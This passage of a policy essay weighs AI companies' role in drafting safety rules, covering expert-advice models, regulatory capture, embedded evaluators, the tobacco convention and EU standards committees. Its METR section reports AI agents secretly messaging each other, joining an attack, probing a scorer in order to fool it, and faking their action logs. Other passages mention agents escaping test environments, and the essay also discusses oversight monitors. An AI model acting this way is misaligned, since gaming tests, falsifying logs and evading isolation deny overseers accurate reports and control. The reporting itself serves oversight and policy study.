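With b = 0.3, the dividing line between the two messages would have to be at 1.1, which is off the scale, so nothing the company says is credible and consulting it leaves the loss at 0.083. Letting it write the rule gives a loss of 0.3², or 0.09, the worst result of all. This holds if the company can go below 0, for instance by writing a rule that overrides existing duties. If 0 is a hard limit, the loss is 0.072, and letting the company write the rule is still slightly better than getting no advice.

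In the example, consulting the company helps only when b is below 0.25, and letting it write the rule helps more at every such level. This counts against the popular compromise in which companies advise but do not write. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar conclusion in a more general setting. He found that handing over the decision works better than asking for advice as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. He also found that a decision-maker who hands over the decision usually does worse by keeping a veto, unless the conflict is extreme.

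Drafters can limit the choices in advance, which is better than either asking the company for advice or handing over the decision. Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013) showed that a decision-maker who does this gets better information from the expert, and can end up better off than by delegating. The simplest limit is a floor, or minimum strictness. The company writes what it likes above the floor, and the drafters stick to it even when the company insists it is too high. The last row of this table applies a floor of 0.3 to the same example.

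| Who decides | Drafters' loss if b = 0.1 | Drafters' loss if b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafters, without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Drafters, after consulting the company | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The company | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| The company, above a floor of 0.3 | 0.015 | 0.054 |

Drafters who can't tell whether b is 0.1 or 0.3 should choose the floor, which has the lowest average loss of the four options and the lowest loss in the worse case.

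Asking a second expert sometimes helps too. In Krishna and Morgan's *A model of expertise* (2001), a decision-maker consults two experts in turn. The second adds nothing if both are biased in the same direction, but consulting both always helps if their biases are opposed. With a chance for rebuttal, the decision-maker may then learn the whole truth. So if every AI company wants laxer rules, asking five of them is hardly better than asking one. Asking two rivals about a clause that would hurt one and help the other is more useful. Campaign groups favor stricter rules, but they rarely know what the companies know, and the model assumes both experts are well informed. The most valuable second adviser is therefore someone who has seen the inside of a company and does not share its interests.

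### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert makes claims that nobody can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with a second family of models, in which experts can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. Silence is then informative. If drafters know that a company counts its safety incidents but refuses to publish the count, they can assume that the number is bad, which gives companies with good numbers a reason to publish. Drafters can't make this inference when they don't know that the information exists. According to a talk OpenAI gave in August, its agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May 2026, but a drafter in June would not have thought to ask about them.

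The model also has no law in it, and a legislature can order a company to hand over documents.

Nobody has measured b, either. It probably differs between companies and between clauses, and real standards differ in many ways besides strictness. The right strictness is also partly a value judgement. A company may know how often its agents escape from a test environment, but it has no special knowledge of how many escapes the public should accept. The arithmetic therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic or Google should write a given standard. People who trust the companies will assume b is about 0.1, people who don't will assume about 0.3, and both groups will reach the conclusion they already held.

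The omissions suggest that drafters should work on checking more facts for themselves, so that they depend less on advice from people with a stake in the rule.

### What METR learned inside OpenAI

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best recent example of outsiders getting such facts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. They read records of about 1,300 agents, including the agents' private reasoning, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

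They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. In over 7% of the records, agents had faked some of the entries showing their actions, though only in small trials.

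Drafters could use all these findings. A containment standard should require developers to check whether agents can reach each other as well as the internet. If a clause relies on activity logs, another clause should protect the logs from the agents. A testing standard should require someone to confirm that the tasks can be done. Company engineers might have suggested all this, but drafters could learn it without giving the engineers a vote.

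The investigators could do this work only because OpenAI let them. OpenAI set the review period to end on 13 July, although the agents compromised more of its own systems after that date. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or whether OpenAI's planned remedies were adequate, all of which someone writing a safety standard would want to know. The Decoder reports that METR had asked to run the models involved and search the training data. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also shut off to its own researchers.

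OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 word-for-word extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. In a footnote, they admitted that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their findings. But investigators who depend on companies for future invitations also have a conflict of interest, though a much smaller one than the company's.

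The later visits suggest that outside drafters can learn what a company knows without having its staff work on the wording. OpenAI had planned for two days, and the investigators began with about 285 records that it had selected. They noticed gaps, asked for more and got a far more complete set on their third visit, after which they substantially revised the report. Written comments would not have achieved this. The visits helped because the investigators could return with better questions, and outside drafters can do the same.

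Access to company material is of limited use to drafters who lack the staff and tools to analyze it. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident they were investigating, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

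### Evaluators who work inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so that they could watch training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. Sam Altman quickly promised the same for OpenAI. If both companies did this in full, it would be hard to argue that the facts come out only when companies take part in drafting.

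Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks on terms, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared leaks of trade secrets, but one person familiar with past dealings said that outsiders may need some of what a company considers secret to judge a model's risk. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full reports and only redacted confidential information.

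On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The findings would be very useful to a drafter deciding whether to require such monitoring. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the company's own tests for traits such as deception.

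None of this gives evaluators the access an employee has. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no evaluator can read the company's internal chat, according to an NPR report carried by Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the pilots but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators examine.

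Some of the terms help anyone who wants to use the results. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals weaken its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm. A drafter would at least know where information is missing. The arrangement is still voluntary, and OpenAI could decline to renew it if it dislikes the first reports.

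### Access without an invitation

Government testing institutes have similarly depended on goodwill. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British institutes, and that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early versions and the final launch candidates. A government institute can combine such access with classified knowledge that no company has.

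A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted legislators to consider making companies submit to investigation after serious incidents, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes. Existing laws already require some disclosure. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and fine those that give false or incomplete answers. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents. Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

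A regulator that can compel companies to disclose information still learns only what it thinks to ask about, and METR's investigators needed three visits to find out which records they were missing. Legal powers probably work best when the regulator also has help from people who know which records to ask for.

Some of those people are independent researchers who find flaws in released models, though a company's terms of service can expose them to legal threats. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) asks developers to promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith. Independent researchers cannot examine models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

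Former employees know the internal systems and no longer answer to the company, which makes them good candidates for the well-informed second expert. Their knowledge goes out of date, and some leave with a grievance, although in Krishna and Morgan's model an opposite bias is what makes the second expert useful. Confidentiality agreements are the bigger obstacle. The Hill quotes an earlier letter in which AI company staff complained that such agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone but the companies. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, staff who saw the dismissals may be more reluctant to answer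 an outsider's questions.

Even well-informed drafters will sometimes write a clause that no engineer can carry out. Company engineers are well placed to catch it by commenting on a draft, as they could during the consultation with companies on the EU code. An engineer who calls a clause impossible has to give a reason, and the drafters can check that reason with an evaluator or one of the engineer's former colleagues before changing the clause.

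## Capture: how companies come to shape the rules that bind them

An engineer who tells drafters that a clause is impossible may be right, mistaken or protecting the company. If drafters keep accepting self-serving advice, the result is regulatory capture. People on opposite sides of AI policy accuse each other of it, so the term needs a definition strict enough to rule out some of the accusations.

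### What counts as capture

The idea of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase. In 1971 he argued that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A favourable rule is worth a lot to each of a few firms, so they organise to get it, while each of millions of customers loses too little to fight it. A government can pay an industry subsidies, keep newcomers out of its market, hold back substitutes or fix prices, and most of these favours involve strict rules for others.

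Fifty years later a retrospective in ProMarket listed five weaknesses of the article, the first being that Stigler "overclaims". Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard professors, had by then set a stricter test in their 2013 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Under their definition, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, anyone who alleges capture has to show:

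- a public interest that the regulation ought to serve
- a consistent or repeated shift away from it, towards the interests of the regulated industry
- intent and action by the industry that brought the shift about.

The public interest is hard to define. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket that it can be inferred from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This approach works well when an agency enforces an old law too loosely, but badly for frontier AI in the United States, where Congress has passed no such law. If companies help write the eventual law, it may favor them and so be a poor measure of the public interest.

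Much of what people call capture fails the test. Lobbying involves intent and action, but a company can lobby and lose, or lobby for something that also benefits the public. Honest advice can change a rule a great deal without harming anyone. An engineer who correctly reports that a safety test doesn't work improves the standard, even if the company saves money. "Ethics washing", in which a company adopts the language of ethics so that legislators see less need to act, is a tactic that amounts to capture only if the rules end up weaker than they should be.

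Looser definitions don't make these distinctions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) quotes the law professor Sidney Shapiro's definition, under which capture occurs when agencies consistently adopt policies that the regulated companies favour. By that definition, an agency that kept adopting good rules would count as captured if companies happened to like them. Reiss (2012) complains that capture has become a "boo-word" that ends discussion. She argues that it is an empirical question whether close ties between an industry and its regulator serve the public.

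Companies can also capture rules by making them too weak, or by making them so costly that smaller rivals cannot comply. A critic who treats a company's opposition to a bill as an attempt to weaken it, and its support as an attempt to burden rivals, will find capture whatever the company does. To tell which is happening, if either, one has to look at whom the clauses bind, what they cost a small firm, and what they let a large one keep doing.

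### The channels

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people who follow American AI policy closely how companies influence it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which ones mattered most at the time.

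Agenda-setting came up most often. It starts before anybody writes a draft. A company publishes its own safety practice, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, and officials with no other starting point treat it as the natural approach. Later debate is about adjusting that approach. Companies can also steer a discussion toward the subjects where they are strongest. A former congressional staffer compared debating technical details with companies to arguing with the military about its own statistics, which the military knows better and can produce at will.

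Companies control information partly by withholding it. Interviewees mentioned how little OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4 compared with its earlier models. Companies also show officials their most responsible projects, which leaves the impression that regulation is hardly necessary. Only one interviewee worried about companies overwhelming officials with more material than they can read.

The influence of research funding is slower. University researchers need computing power that only large companies can supply, so they drift towards questions that interest those companies. Drafters who consult academics instead of the companies may still get advice that the companies have shaped. This does not require anyone to lie because, as the same former staffer observed, a company can support people who already agree with it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology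 companies also generate and control the data that researchers need to study their products.

According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), industry funded only 9% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, up from 0.6% in 1998, and public and non-profit institutions were still the main funders. Researchers may also depend on companies for computing power or a second job. At a conference on fairness in AI, one interviewee asked a small group of corporate critics how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large share had.

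Staff also move between government and industry. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had been critical of technology companies, joined the AI start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from duties in the EU AI Act. In Washington, a top aide to the Senate majority leader went to Microsoft, which later became the only company with two representatives at the senator's first AI forum. The people who write the first AI rules will be especially valuable to companies afterwards, and they know this as they write them. Wei and colleagues' interviewees disagreed about how much this movement of staff had mattered so far.

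Prestige also gives companies influence, though its effect is harder to identify. Some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO", as one interviewee put it. Executives who opposed regulation told officials that people who build AI understand it and therefore don't fear it. This argument has become harder to make since more than a thousand AI company employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing development.

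Wei and colleagues did not choose their interviewees at random, and a channel that most of them named does not necessarily change the most rules. Showing them a list of channels probably also led them to name more. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured, but they feared it would be, mainly through weak rules or no rules at all. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition.

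### Newer attempts to measure it

Birhane and colleagues tried to count instances of capture in news articles. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and looked for them in 100 articles, 75 of which came from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles had none.

This shows how often journalists report conduct that the researchers regard as capture. It does not show that companies changed a rule. For example, breaking an existing copyright or privacy law counts as a mechanism even if no regulation changes. Two people coded each article separately and initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for just 21 of the 100. They agreed on none for 35, and settled the differences by discussion. The results also depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles the researchers collected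 themselves and in 3% of the Reuters sample. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure the extent of capture.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined the written comments that American agencies receive on proposed rules and requests for information. The researchers extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related dockets. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence, we would expect businesses to cite more. The researchers found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

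They may have missed some company material because they removed reports that commenters attached to their submissions. A company that sent three pages of argument and a 60-page technical annex would seem to have supplied little evidence. They also didn't trace whether any comment changed a rule. They cite research by Yackee and others in which businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, and a study by Love in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Comments are public and anyone can answer them, so if companies have undue influence, they more likely get it in private meetings or before the draft exists.

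### The argument for exclusion, premise by premise

The argument from capture starts from two premises of the general case for exclusion, that AI companies would gain from some bad rules and that a role in drafting helps them get those rules. These premises justify keeping companies out only if exclusion noticeably reduces the companies' influence and that reduction is worth more than the knowledge the drafters lose.

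Events in September 2026 seem to count against the premise about the companies' interests. AI Central, a newsletter hostile to the White House accord, says all six signatories had publicly asked for more than they signed. The accord has 308 words, uses "should" throughout and sets no deadlines or penalties. But AI Central's examples come from only two signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for slower development and embedded evaluators, and OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California safety bills. Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the accord, had instead wanted each firm to remain responsible for itself.

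The episode can also support excluding companies from drafting, since the company that wanted the least wrote the text. Public requests for regulation commit a company to little, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. The premise still holds in a modest form. Companies don't always want weak rules, but each would gain from some bad ones, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company is asking for one.

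The premise that a drafting role gives companies the means to bend a rule is easier to defend, because whoever proposes the wording chooses which options the others discuss. Rivals and critics on the committee, the safeguard usually cited, will notice a clause that favours one company over another, but they are less likely to notice one that helps every company in the room.

The most doubtful claim is that excluding companies would reduce their influence, because a company barred from drafting can still lobby before and afterwards. The counts in this table come from Wei and colleagues, and the last column is a rough judgement.

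| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 | Effect of keeping companies out of drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Small, since it starts before the drafting |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 | Small, unless drafters also refuse to meet companies |
| Influence through academia | 10 | None |
| Control of information | 9 | None, or companies may share less |
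| Status | 7 | Some, because executives are not in the room |
| Influence through the media | 7 | None |

Excluding companies from drafting still changes what their lobbyists have to do. A company that helps write a text can keep a clause out without outsiders ever learning that someone proposed it. If independent drafters publish a text that contains the clause, the company has to persuade someone to delete it, and outsiders can see the deletion. This advantage exists only when the drafters publish their drafts. The coalition behind the March declaration did not let outsiders see what it had rejected.

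METR's visits to OpenAI suggest that investigators could give drafters much of the knowledge they would lose by excluding the companies, provided that someone can compel the companies to grant access.

### The charge that safety rules protect the incumbents

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman, fears capture through overly strict rules. In what he called his personal opinion, he said that companies asking for new regulations and an antitrust exemption were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He didn't name Anthropic, but Amodei had asked the previous week for a waiver that would let rivals coordinate on safety. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues more generally that lawmakers who hurry to protect people from technology may expose them to capture instead,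 especially where the industry changes fast, knows more than its regulator and concentrates its resources in a few firms.

Safety rules can favour large firms over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. American drug companies have to prove that a new drug is safe and effective, which large firms can afford much more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. Neither example shows that the rule was a mistake, because a safety rule can protect incumbents and still be worth having. If a rule helps large firms, regulators have reason to redesign it or exempt small firms before they consider dropping it.

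Whether safety rules would be a serious barrier in frontier AI depends on what else keeps newcomers out. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought it made no sense to worry about this when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that Ferguson took a similar view in August, calling competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and seeing the larger risks in chips, power and construction. Another interviewee said in 2024 that AI companies weren't seeking protection because they had yet to turn their models into successful products, but they have since done so.

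The charge has more force for companies below the frontier. AI Central argues that if Congress turned the September accord into law, developers of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and mid-sized competitors would have to build the internal controls that the signatories already have. This would depend on whether the law exempted them. More generally, Moss and Carpenter doubt the old view that powerful firms inevitably buy barriers to entry. They find it hard to reconcile with modern health, safety and environmental regulation, much of which applies across many industries.

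People who accuse companies of capture have interests too. Aidan Gomez of Cohere competes with the companies he accuses, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture serve their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the risk of capture as an argument against a central AI regulator, and adds that lawyers, teachers and media companies could use such a regulator to protect themselves from AI. This would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, because those groups are not the regulated industry, but the public could lose just as much.

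People who distrust the companies can therefore still disagree about whether to regulate them. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, told ABC News in *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) that self-regulation by large technology companies was "a proven failure", and she wanted Congress to step in. Ferguson is equally suspicious of the companies, but his suspicion makes him wary of the rules they ask for.

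### The European experts and their red lines

In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people from universities, civil society and industry. The group published its ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI in April 2019. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher in the group, immediately attacked the guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as ethics washing.

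By his account, the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, a machine learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. The group's chair, a former Nokia executive, asked whether they could remove the word "non-negotiable". Then many industry representatives, and other members who wanted a more positive document, insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" as well. The final guidelines discuss citizen scoring and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns" but do not prohibit them.

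Outsiders rarely get a closer view of capture in progress than this. Industry members pushed for the change, and the text moved in the direction industry wanted. Carpenter's suggestion about statutes also gives a partial answer on the public interest, because the EU AI Act later banned some forms of social scoring.

The case is weaker on the requirement of a consistent shift. In June 2019 the same group, with the same companies in it, recommended a ban on mass-scale scoring of individuals. If its industry members controlled the group in April, they no longer did by June, or perhaps they had objected to the tone of an ethics document more than to the ban. The AI Act does exclude military uses, but defence is largely a matter for national governments, which explains the omission better than corporate pressure does. Metzinger's account is also only one participant's, and he says a company employee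 helped him write the red lines. His account is good evidence that company members can soften a text, but it doesn't show that they captured European AI policy.

### A bill written by a company it would bind

In autumn 2026 Anthropic privately gave members of Congress a draft federal bill on frontier AI. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would regularly review developers and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk of a kind the bill lists.

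Ferguson's charge applies poorly to the bill. The framework Anthropic published in June would cover only developers of very large models with more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. It would bind Anthropic itself and impose no duties on start-ups.

The worry that the bill is too weak is more serious. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident had done that much damage, although the bill covers future risk, so a past near miss could still count as evidence. Only the Commerce Department could have a model blocked or suspended, and it would have to ask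 a federal judge in Washington. That summer, federal restrictions had made Anthropic suspend two of its models for several weeks, so the company has an obvious interest in limiting who can do it again.

The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. One national rule could be better than fifty state ones, and the draft borrows language from California's laws. But the states have been writing binding rules while Congress has not, so a company might accept new federal duties in exchange for an end to stricter state ones. A legislator would have to compare each state duty the bill removes with its federal replacement to judge the trade.

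All of this is unusually detailed lobbying, but it isn't capture, because no policy has changed. Excluding companies from drafting would not prevent it, since the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government and anyone may send Congress a draft bill. Legislators can compare Anthropic's proposal with several competing ones. But if they use Anthropic's as their starting text, the company will have set the agenda, even if every clause changes later.

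### The tobacco rule

The best-known legal model for keeping an industry away from policy is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, which has more than 180 parties and which the United States signed but never ratified. The article obliges governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines from 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and openly where possible. They should require the companies to provide information. They should not accept voluntary codes in place of binding law, nor should they accept legislation that the industry drafted or helped to draft.

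Of the five roles a company can play, the tobacco guidelines require supplying facts and forbid writing, voting and paying. Governments that applied them to AI would have to reject Anthropic's bill and could not accept the White House accord in place of a law.

The comparison between AI and tobacco companies partly holds. In 1954 American cigarette makers published a joint promise to fund research on smoking and cooperate with public health officials, then spent decades casting doubt on the evidence. Birhane and colleagues say the tobacco industry's tactics include manipulating information, using one level of law to override another, and offering substitutes for regulation. Critics say AI companies now do all three. Critics also accuse AI companies of supporting regulation that keeps out competitors, which has a precedent in tobacco. In 2009 Philip Morris supported a law that put cigarettes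 under the Food and Drug Administration, and rivals called it the Marlboro Monopoly Act because they expected its advertising restrictions to protect the market leader.

The differences between tobacco and AI matter more for drafting. Cigarettes kill people who use them as intended, so the tobacco guidelines can start from a fundamental conflict between the industry and public health, and policy aims to reduce smoking. Few governments want their citizens to stop using AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and the beneficial use of AI was the second most common goal. Companies and the public share some of these goals.

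Drafters of tobacco rules also need little from the companies. Taxes, advertising bans and smoke-free buildings work without anyone knowing how a cigarette factory operates. Independent scientists can also buy cigarettes and test them, which isn't possible with an AI model that its developer uses only internally.

The evidence also differs. Governments agreed to Article 5.3 after lawsuits had uncovered millions of pages of internal documents showing that tobacco companies had deceived the public for decades. Nobody has produced comparable proof about AI companies, and several of their leaders warn publicly about the dangers of their own products. Supporters of exclusion can fairly reply that the tobacco documents took some forty years to come out. A government that doesn't want to wait that long could adopt the less drastic parts of the guidelines now, by publishing records of its meetings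 with AI companies and requiring them to disclose what they know.

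## Drafting bodies where companies and civil society sit together

Drafters can include both companies and their critics, as multi-stakeholder bodies do, so that each side can challenge the other's claims before the wording is final. Krishna and Morgan's model gives some reason to expect this to work. In the model, advisers with opposed biases can reveal more information than advisers biased in the same direction.

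Organisers of such bodies usually promise "participation", which can mean a seat, a voice or a say. A group has a seat if it may attend and read the papers. It has a voice if it also has the staff, time and knowledge to propose wording that the others must answer. It has a say if the text is hard to pass over its objection. A trade union that sends one overworked official to a committee of engineers may have a seat but little voice and no say.

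### Why a third party might prevent capture

Ian Ayres, a law professor, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, made the best-known argument for including public-interest groups in *Tripartism* (1991). They argued that a regulator and a firm both do better if the firm complies willingly and the regulator doesn't fight over every detail. But this cooperation depends on repeated dealings and some discretion, which also make it easier for the firm to win the regulator over. A government could prevent that by rotating its inspectors and binding them with rigid rules, but it would also lose the cooperation.

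Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group three powers. It would receive all the information the regulator has, take part when the regulator and the firm negotiate a deal, and be able to sue or prosecute the firm on the same terms as the regulator. A firm would then gain little from winning over the regulator alone, because the group could bring the case itself.

A civil society group that sits with companies might become too lenient towards them. One proposed remedy is to let other groups compete for its seat, so that a rival could expose the leniency and replace it.

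For the scheme to work, the groups need money that doesn't come from the firm and people who can understand the information. They also have to accept reasonable deals, because a group that wants to punish the firm whatever it does would destroy the cooperation the scheme is meant to protect. Campaign groups whose donors like confrontation may find this difficult.

Ayres and Braithwaite wrote mainly about enforcing rules, so their argument applies only partly to drafting. Nobody can prosecute a bad clause, and the nearest equivalent is to vote against it or, for a group without a vote, to threaten to leave publicly. Equal access to the regulator's information is also less useful in AI, where the regulator often knows far less than the company.

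### Who got into Bletchley

The host of a meeting decides who attends, which makes the choice hard to contest. Before the Bletchley summit of November 2023, more than 100 organisations signed a letter calling it a missed opportunity. They objected to its "closed-door" format and to companies shaping the rules for systems they had built. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* reports that the signatories wanted the people most exposed to AI's harms to have a seat and meaningful input into decisions. The Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, helped to coordinate the letter.

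Some civil society groups did attend, and they complained too. Twelve organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), signed a statement on the first day. In CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), they warned that such a small group could not speak for everyone affected, and that treating a narrow part of the industry as the main experts would further concentrate its power. The next day, Amba Kak, who runs the AI Now Institute, told ministers and company executives that she was "one of woefully few civil society voices in the room". In *Remarks from AI Now ED Amba Kak on Day 2* (2023), she accepted that companies had something to contribute but wanted people who represent the public to drive the discussion.

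Companies had no vote on the Bletchley Declaration either, since governments negotiated it. The complaints were mostly about who set the agenda, so a fairer choice of participants would only partly have addressed them. The invited groups wanted enforceable rules against harms that AI was already causing, such as discrimination, while the British government had organised the summit around the risks of frontier models. Additional critics could have disputed that focus, but only after the government had chosen it.

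### How an AI standard gets written

Civil society has firmer rights in the committees that write Europe's AI standards, and the texts matter more. The EU AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, and leaves much of the detail to standards that the European Commission orders from two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the corresponding legal duty (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards are voluntary, but following them will be the easiest way for most companies to obey the law.

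The two organisations set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. A draft standard normally goes through these steps:

1. The Commission issues a request that lists the subjects to cover.
2. Experts in working groups write the text. National standards bodies appoint them, but in the group they speak for themselves or their employers.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), anyone with a stake in a member country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body.
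4. National delegations vote, following positions that "mirror committees" have agreed at home.
5. The Commission checks the text against the law and decides whether to publish the reference.

The working groups decide by consensus, which in standards work means that no important group sustains its opposition on a substantive issue. A decision can therefore pass while a few members still oppose it. This favours participants who can persist, because an objection counts only while someone keeps turning up to make it.

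Attending committee meetings is expensive because experts generally pay for their own travel and hotels, and the committee doesn't pay them for their time. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, quotes an officer of one national committee who said that about twenty people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. A person from a non-profit said it had taken nine months just to get access to the documents.

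A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to share a line manager. Camille Dornier, who had followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said she had seen experts from different countries defend the same company's comments. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position agreed in their own country, but they usually have some influence over it.

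EU law gives four organisations a right to take part, on behalf of small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU funding for this but cannot vote.

ISO and IEC use a similar system of national delegations internationally, and their joint AI committee is called SC 42. The four European organisations have no automatic right to attend it, and following it as well would roughly double their costs. Little is known about who attends, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to rely on a 2004 study of ISO, which found that industry and consultants made up half the participants and NGOs 3%.

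### Counting the members of JTC 21

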